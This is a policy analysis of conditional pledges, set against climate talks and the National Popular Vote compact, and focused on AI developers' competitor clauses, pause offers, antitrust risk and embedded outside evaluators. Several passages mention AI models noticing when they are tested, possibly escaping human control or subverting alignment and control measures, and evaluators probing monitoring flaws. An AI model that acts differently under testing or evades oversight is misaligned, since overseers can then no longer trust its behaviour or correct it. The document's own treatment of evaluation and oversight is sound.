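The EU had more success with a narrower demand. The environmental group Bellona (2011) reported that, at the Durban climate conference in 2011, the EU would extend its Kyoto Protocol commitments only if countries began talks on a successor agreement that would apply by 2020 at the latest. Countries agreed to start the talks, the EU extended its commitments, and the talks produced the Paris Agreement of 2015. Opening negotiations required much less of China and the United States than cutting emissions did, and it was clear whether talks had begun.

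At the 2022 conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, the EU's climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered to support a fund for countries damaged by climate change if all countries made a stronger commitment to phase out fossil fuels. The final deal included the fund but not the stronger commitment, according to The Japan Times (2023). Europe had threatened to withhold something developing countries badly wanted, but it accepted the deal, perhaps because its negotiators thought that leaving with no deal would be worse. If so, their threat had the same weakness as the one in Ash and Birch's all-three offer.

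Other governments distrusted conditions altogether. When China indicated it might accept legally binding cuts on certain terms, the American negotiator Todd Stern compared its position to Swiss cheese, according to Bellona. He wanted every major country to accept commitments with the same legal force and no conditions, including conditions on financing.

### The Paris pledges

The Paris Agreement lets each country write its own pledge and attach its own conditions. Heitzig and colleagues think that very few pledges use conditions, and that most of those that do are too vague, or too hard to compare with other countries' pledges, to have much effect. Aklin and colleagues count more than 120 conditional pledges, which seems to conflict with this view. But their count includes pledges that depend only on money from abroad, whereas Heitzig and colleagues may have been looking for conditions that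 could set off a chain of matching cuts.

A country that promises a further 10% cut "with adequate international support" has not told donors how much to pay, by when, or whether loans count. If it asked for $2 billion a year in grants by 2030, donors could add up their contributions and know when they had met the condition. Countries' offers can also be hard to compare. One country may measure its cut from its 1990 emissions, another from the emissions it expects in 2030, and a third per unit of economic output. Even if all three conditions were precise, no country could easily tell whether the others' offers met its own condition.

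Heitzig and colleagues expect this to improve if some countries make exact offers early. A country that wants its own offer to trigger others would then have a reason to use the same units. In many countries, citizens or campaign groups could also sue a government that ignored a conditional commitment that parliament had made law. However, countries already doing a great deal without conditions have less left to offer. The same would be true of an AI developer that already tests thoroughly, so a scheme that rewards only new promises could put the most careful company at a disadvantage.

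### An exact trigger: the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

Heitzig and colleagues took a US electoral agreement, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, as their model. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins that state, so a candidate can become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016. States that join the compact agree by law to give their electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once members control at least 270 of the 538 electors, the majority needed to elect a president. Until then, they allocate their electors as before.

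The campaign began in 2006. NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026) reports that Virginia joined in April 2026, bringing the total to 222 electoral votes from 18 states and the District of Columbia. In November the compact was still 48 votes short of the 270 it needs to take effect.

That month's elections gave Democrats full control of five more states, with 61 electoral votes in total: Pennsylvania (19), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). If no other state joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of the other three, because the five states have only 42 votes without Pennsylvania and 46 without Michigan. To apply to the next presidential election, the compact must reach 270 votes by 20 July 2028, according to Worcester (2026), in *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote*.

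Anyone can add up the members' electoral votes, but no similar sum could show whether the condition for Europe's 30% target had been met. A member therefore cannot claim that the others' efforts were inadequate, and a state that ignored its duty after the total reached 270 would be breaking its own law. A state that withdraws from the compact in the last six months of a presidential term remains bound until the next president has taken office, so it cannot see who is winning and then withdraw in time for that election.

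The duty could be hard to carry out. Kamala Harris won every current member of the compact in 2024, but Donald Trump won the national vote. Freedom Bunker's *The Electoral College May Be The Next Victim Of The 2026 Midterms* (2026) points out that all of them would have had to give their electors to Trump if the compact had been in force with its present members. No member has yet had to keep its promise in such a case, so twenty years of membership are little evidence that all of them would.

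An exact trigger also does not make the deal attractive to the states needed to complete it. Most current members are safely Democratic, and presidential candidates largely ignore them. The five states that could supply the missing votes are all battlegrounds, whose influence would shrink under a national vote. Nevada's governor vetoed membership for that reason in 2019, according to Daily Kos' *Nevada takes first key step toward joining pact to elect president*. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, used to support the compact but has not recently said whether her state should join, according to NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026). Her silence may have other causes, but supporting the compact was safer when it had no chance of taking effect, as the bluffing calculation predicts.

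The test-ban treaty and the compact both have exact conditions for taking effect, and neither has met them. The treaty needs every state on a list of 44, including North Korea, whereas the compact needs only to reach a numerical threshold, which it can do without Texas or Florida. A threshold lets supporters seek other members when one refuses. A named list makes sense only where the agreement would fail in its purpose without a particular member. China thought that was true of India in 1996, and a developer may think it true of its closest rival, but few of the 44 states could have threatened the test ban's purpose by staying out.

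Opponents of the compact also know when to act. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department would challenge it, up to the Supreme Court if necessary. The Constitution bars states from making compacts with one another without Congress's consent, and legal scholars disagree about whether this compact needs it. States joined by ordinary statute, so later legislatures can also repeal their membership outside the restricted period. Opponents in Colorado forced a referendum on membership in 2020, and voters kept the state in by 52% to 48%.

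## What developers did with pledges that depend on rivals

AI developers were making promises that depended on their rivals years before they discussed pacing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that companies in the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the charter to show that the company recognised the danger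 of a race.

If OpenAI kept this promise, it would leave the race without the rival having to promise anything in return. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will seldom decide that one qualifies. The promise also assumes a clear leader. If several companies are only a few months apart, then when a rival is within two years of AGI, OpenAI will be about as close. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called on developers to keep competing while they agreed on common standards.

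OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain yearly rate, which it did not specify, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

### The competitor clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out if-then commitments about dangerous capabilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the thirteen measured risk partly against competitors' models.

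OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed competitor clause. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model has High biological capability, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat is Critical, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

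The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

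OpenAI makes these judgements itself. An internal group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because the clause also covers Critical models, a rival's recklessness could apparently free OpenAI even from its duty to halt. Rivals' conduct is also a factor in ordinary release decisions, because the internal group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it assesses safeguards. The three conditions do not seem to apply to those decisions.

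In its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a model without safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

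Other companies wrote looser clauses. All the entries below except the last come from the policies that Williams and colleagues examined.

| Policy | What rivals do | What the company may then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Do not adopt similar protocols | Possibly not adopt its own |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Make similarly capable models public with weaker security | Lower its own security level |
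| Meta, February 2025 | Already make the same catastrophe possible | Treat its own model as below the critical threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pass a threshold, or are about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Are too close behind for it to have a significant lead | Continue development without pausing |

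Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* became somewhat firmer over time. The September 2025 version dropped the line that made adoption depend on other organisations, but it still said that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer provides similar protection.

Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Policy easier to loosen in response to rivals. The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By October 2024, the company could do so if a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore lower its safeguards based on a forecast, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has acted.

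Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The duty to pause therefore depends on rivals' progress instead of their safeguards, so even a very careful competitor can release Anthropic from it by catching up. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says Amodei stated in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "significant" means more than that, the duty will seldom apply. If every developer adopted the same rule, only one with a clear lead would ever have to pause, so none would have to in a close race.

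### How a clause can lower everyone's safeguards

The argument for a competitor clause is that some safeguards become pointless once a rival goes without them. If a terrorist can get help from one developer's unprotected model, strict safeguards at another developer annoy that developer's customers and may protect nobody. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it said its contribution to the risk would be "small".

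To apply the argument, Ash has to establish that Cedar's model is as capable as its own but has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic could not yet tell whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the relevant threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections. It would know much less about a rival's model, and the rival may keep some safeguards secret.

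Ash also has to show that weaker safeguards would not add to the danger. The terrorist may not know about Cedar's model, may find it harder to use, or may get further by using both models. Accidents are a separate problem, because more people will receive harmful medical advice as more people use poorly protected models. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, if the risks are independent.

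OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival may not prevent a race to the bottom if companies misjudge one another's safeguards. Suppose safeguards range in strength from 0 to 10, and Ash and Birch both start at 8. Each may go down to one point above where it believes the other is, and each underestimates the other by two points. Ash thinks Birch is at 6, so it drops to 7. Birch then thinks Ash is at 5 and drops to 6, after which Ash drops to 5. They keep going down even though neither intends to be less careful than the other. This happens whenever companies underestimate each other by more than the margin they promise to keep. Public acknowledgement could stop the process if Birch responded to Ash's first announcement with evidence of its real safeguards, but Birch may not want to reveal them.

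A competitor clause might also discourage a company from being the first to weaken its safeguards. If Cedar expects Ash and Birch to follow within weeks, it may decide that weakening its safeguards to win customers is not worthwhile, because it would soon lose the advantage. This works only on a company that wants a commercial advantage and expects a quick response. A company that considers the safeguards useless would be pleased to see its rivals drop theirs. If Ash and Birch did respond by weakening their safeguards, they would also put the public at risk, as well as hurting Cedar.

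A fixed baseline avoids much of the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes standards set at a particular date from those that measure only the added risk in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). OpenAI's biological threshold already compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 cannot change that comparison, but the competitor clause can still change how OpenAI responds to the result.

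Companies may face lawsuits if they use clauses that make their pledges depend on rivals. Williams and colleagues compare these companies to the owners of asbestos mines. If a worker fell ill after working at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause the illness, each owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway. A developer that introduced a safeguard and then removed it would also struggle to claim it had not foreseen the danger.

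### Offers to slow down if others do

In 2026 developers also began to describe conditions under which they would do more. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if others paused too, but a statement this general gives rivals no specific terms to accept.

Anthropic was more specific in its June essay, writing that a pause would require several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic thus listed most of what complete terms contain, but left the terms themselves for later. According to Felstead, it planned to spend the following months discussing coordination options with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

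The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". If that is right, even an insincere company could have made the offer without risk.

A sincere company might have set the same condition, so the condition alone does not show that Anthropic was bluffing. Its later conduct is better evidence, because a company that was bluffing would not want the condition to be met. In September Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise about pacing. This removed one obstacle to a pause by making Anthropic's own conduct easier to check, but it did not guarantee that companies in other countries would join.

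Anthropic could answer the criticism more fully by offering a smaller slowdown with conditions that are easier to meet. For example, it could offer to slow down for two weeks in every quarter if the other American developers did the same, and for longer if Chinese developers joined. Amodei's September plan is roughly similar, with one step for Anthropic alone, another for companies in democratic countries and a third for the whole world. But the company committed only to the first step.

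It is also unclear whether the June offer still stands, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause. Mowshowitz reads this as an objection to America pausing while China continues, which would be compatible with a pause that everyone joined. But Amodei also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and both reasons would apply even if China paused. He did say that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That promise does not depend on rivals, but only Anthropic can say when its condition has been met.

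### A pledge for researchers

The proposed walk-out pledge would let researchers make a conditional offer without their employers' involvement. Its author suggests first asking researchers which conditions they would accept. Those who signed would stop capability work for an agreed number of months once enough others at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

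A website would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies. Signatories would know when a walk-out was near, but they could not tell whether a particular rival's staff had signed. Somebody at Anthropic who feared that walking out would help xAI would get little reassurance from these numbers. Naming the companies would solve this, but would also make it easier for employers to pressure their staff.

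Signing the walk-out pledge would be a stronger signal than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, provided the walk-out had a real chance of happening. Signatories could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Nobody has had to take that risk yet, because the author was asking for advice and could not organise the pledge. A walk-out may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work. Tech Trenches cites Anthropic's own measure, in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026.

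### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced two steps that did not depend on its rivals. One was postponing pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reported that Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

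UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

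A company with a three-month lead can give up six weeks, about half of that lead, and still be ahead. This may be why Anthropic could take the step alone despite its warning in June about lone pauses. Unilateral restraint of this kind can last only as long as the leader's advantage, unless the company is willing to fall behind.

Anthropic's second step is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research intended to make later models more capable. Safety and security work are exempt. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If it would have made them 10% faster, they lose about a day and a half of work at the old pace. If it would have doubled their speed, they lose 14 days. Amodei compared the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which fits because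 the wait slows progress most when AI speeds up research most. He wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check either step. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company decides when its safety work is good enough and what counts as capability research or safety research. The essay does not say that anyone will log how researchers use a new model during the 14 days. An embedded evaluator could check both steps if Anthropic gave it that task and let it publish its findings. Amodei warns in his own essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

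The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, provides some outside evidence for the delay. In it, the company told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus also makes the November announcement less impressive. If the two delays are the same, Anthropic had decided on the delay before the essay appeared, and had described it to investors as a risk before presenting it to the public as an example of safety.

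Anthropic also released its products on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models came out three weeks before the November one. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but a stock index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares. The rise therefore does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it does not suggest that they punished it either.

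### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control over the future. It said every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment, but did not make its own conditional on theirs.

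OpenAI complained about acting alone. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it often made safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals followed. The pause is better evidence than the statement that OpenAI was willing to slow down, but it came soon after a series of security failures at the company, so OpenAI may have been protecting itself as much as the public.

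OpenAI proposed setting the thresholds using perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely continuations. A perplexity threshold could be as exact as the 270 electoral votes in the popular vote compact, but only if everyone calculates perplexity the same way. A company that tested its model on harder text would get a worse score and could take longer to reach a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News.

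OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity results anyway, which gives rivals something to match. But it set no threshold or date, and did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### When parallel offers become an agreement

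American antitrust law lets competitors behave alike if each decides independently, so two companies don't break it merely by publishing similar proposals on the same day. The legal risk begins when each company's restraint depends on the other's. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent several film distributors the same letter, openly addressed to all of them, and they adopted its demands. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it with one another, but the Supreme Court held that knowing of the joint plan and going along with it was enough to violate the law.

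A published offer can cause legal trouble even if no one accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a conference call that the company would end a price war if its only rival did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, without claiming that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled. An AI developer's offer could take the same form, though its motive would be better than raising prices.

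Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each publish "I will slow down if both others have published this same text". The identical wording avoids the problem of circular promises, but it also makes the three statements look like a contract to a court. If Ash instead delays a model for its own safety reasons, and would do so whatever the others did, it has made no agreement with them. A delay like Anthropic's in November therefore carries less antitrust risk than the conditional pause it described in June.

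In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Felstead applies this reasoning to coordinated pausing, the scheme in which several developers stop related work after one model fails a test.

| How the pause works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
| --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
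| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High, because a court might condemn it without hearing any justification |
| A law requires the pause | Little, because the companies are obeying the law |

A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it agreed to weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials decided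 not to.

### What a lawful route would need

Companies can reduce these risks by sharing incident reports or testing one another's models without agreeing to produce less, although Felstead warns that exchanging commercially sensitive information can create its own problems. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would treat a proposed arrangement, but a favourable answer would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024. By June 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause.

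Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds, the companies would not need to agree with one another. He does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, because they could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion, but he supports a narrow exception with conditions to prevent that. He thought in June that no such law was imminent.

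Amodei had come to a similar view by November. In September he had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. His second essay proposed a law under which a government agency could block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Competitors may legally lobby together for a law that restricts them all, so OpenAI and Anthropic could jointly support specific thresholds in Congress with much less legal risk than if they promised each other to observe them. Such a law would bind even a holdout such as Cedar, if it was subject to American law. A Chinese developer could continue as before, and restraining it would still take an agreement between governments.

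## What happened when companies agreed to outside testing and evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. A year later, both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The 2026 pledges are the closest thing so far to a trial of matching promises in AI, because the pledges and much of what the companies then agreed with evaluators are public.

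### Testing each other's models

In the 2025 exercise, each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings, according to OpenAI. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reported that OpenAI found the Claude models good at obeying the higher-ranking instruction when two conflicted, but easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their rules. The Claude models also often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and got more wrong. Anthropic thought o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models but was worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

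Each company therefore published some results that made its rival look better. A rival's tests can also reveal problems that a company's own tests miss. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

But neither company gave up much. The public could already use the models, and neither company had to show the other an unreleased model or a training record. The earlier reasoning about bluffing implies that even an insincere company would keep a promise that requires so little, so the exercise is weak evidence of what either would do if more were at stake. It does show that the two could cooperate during a dispute. Earlier in the month of publication, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use.

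Neither company appears to have announced a second round, and no third developer appears to have joined. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a different exercise with several developers. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* after the companies had approved the release of their own confidential information. Using METR as an intermediary let a company have an unreleased model examined without showing it to competitors.

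### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Companies had usually invited outside testers to examine a finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gave three reasons why this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Apollo argued that testing a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

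That summer, after the attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material to read that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

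From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also tried a longer arrangement with one researcher each. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and its devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

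### A pledge, a match and five conditions

On 12 September 2026, Amodei unconditionally committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them. That same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

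Anthropic's pledge resembled the leader's contribution in the experiments where one participant gives first and hopes that others will follow. Anthropic had already committed itself, so Altman's promise did not depend on anything that had yet to happen. In the earlier calculation, an insincere developer can bluff safely when its condition is unlikely to be met. Altman did not have that protection, so an insincere promise would have been safe for him only if breaking it would do him little harm.

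The effect of promising evaluators "employee-like access" depended on whether anyone could tell if the promise had been broken. The phrase is unclear because a payroll clerk and the head of a training team are both employees but see very different things. It also doesn't specify how many evaluators a company must admit, how long they can stay, or whether the company can edit their reports.

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, that filled in many of these details. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), companies and evaluators should meet at least five conditions:

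- Evaluators are independent and control their own reports. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
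- The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and their funding continues after such findings.
- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one.

OpenAI published its own text on 22 September, with four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company has broken a promise.

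### What the companies signed

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported in mid-October that both companies first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Reuters also quoted an unnamed source who said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms in more detail.

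On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain those two evaluators' terms. The September pledges promised employee-like access but left most of the following terms open.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
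| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert the means of aligning and controlling them | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | "Ongoing", according to the September pledge |
| Evaluators | Six people | People whom OpenAI has approved | Six people |
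| Access to systems | Code, data, training results and unfinished versions, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests and records | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team like colleagues |
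| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | METR's assessments, with no veto for Anthropic |
| What evaluators may say about withheld information | How redactions affect the conclusions | What OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | Whether they consider the redactions justified, without revealing the content |

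Apollo's terms also cover what its evaluators hear in conversation. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, they can publish something an OpenAI employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that something was left out, but not how serious it was.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR decides what to investigate within that run. It will also test whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour, but the two organisations were still discussing the scope of these tests in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Goodfire, which develops tools for studying what happens inside models, will mainly help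 OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the Forum's conditions on publication and contact with staff, but it gives METR less access than the Forum's conditions require. The Forum would exempt only data belonging to customers and other third parties, while Anthropic also withholds its model architecture. The company worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, though it says it will generally try to share the architecture when something important depends on it.

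Anthropic also has only one organisation, METR, at the highest of the three levels of access it is creating. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. OpenAI better meets the condition of admitting several organisations. One of them, Transluce, can take concerns directly to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. But OpenAI restricts the evaluators' conversations with staff far more than the Forum recommends.

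### A first phase or a retreat

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. She added that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter the employees with the most worrying information.

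OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. The company also said that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which went further, and took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge. He still welcomed the agreements because the evaluators were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

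Both readings fit what happened in November. A company that wants to give full access might begin with short pilots, since it has to learn how to let outsiders into its most sensitive systems. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that employee-like access was possible by mid-October, but not that OpenAI could have arranged it as quickly after a summer of security failures. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, and OpenAI has not said when any evaluator will have employee-like access.

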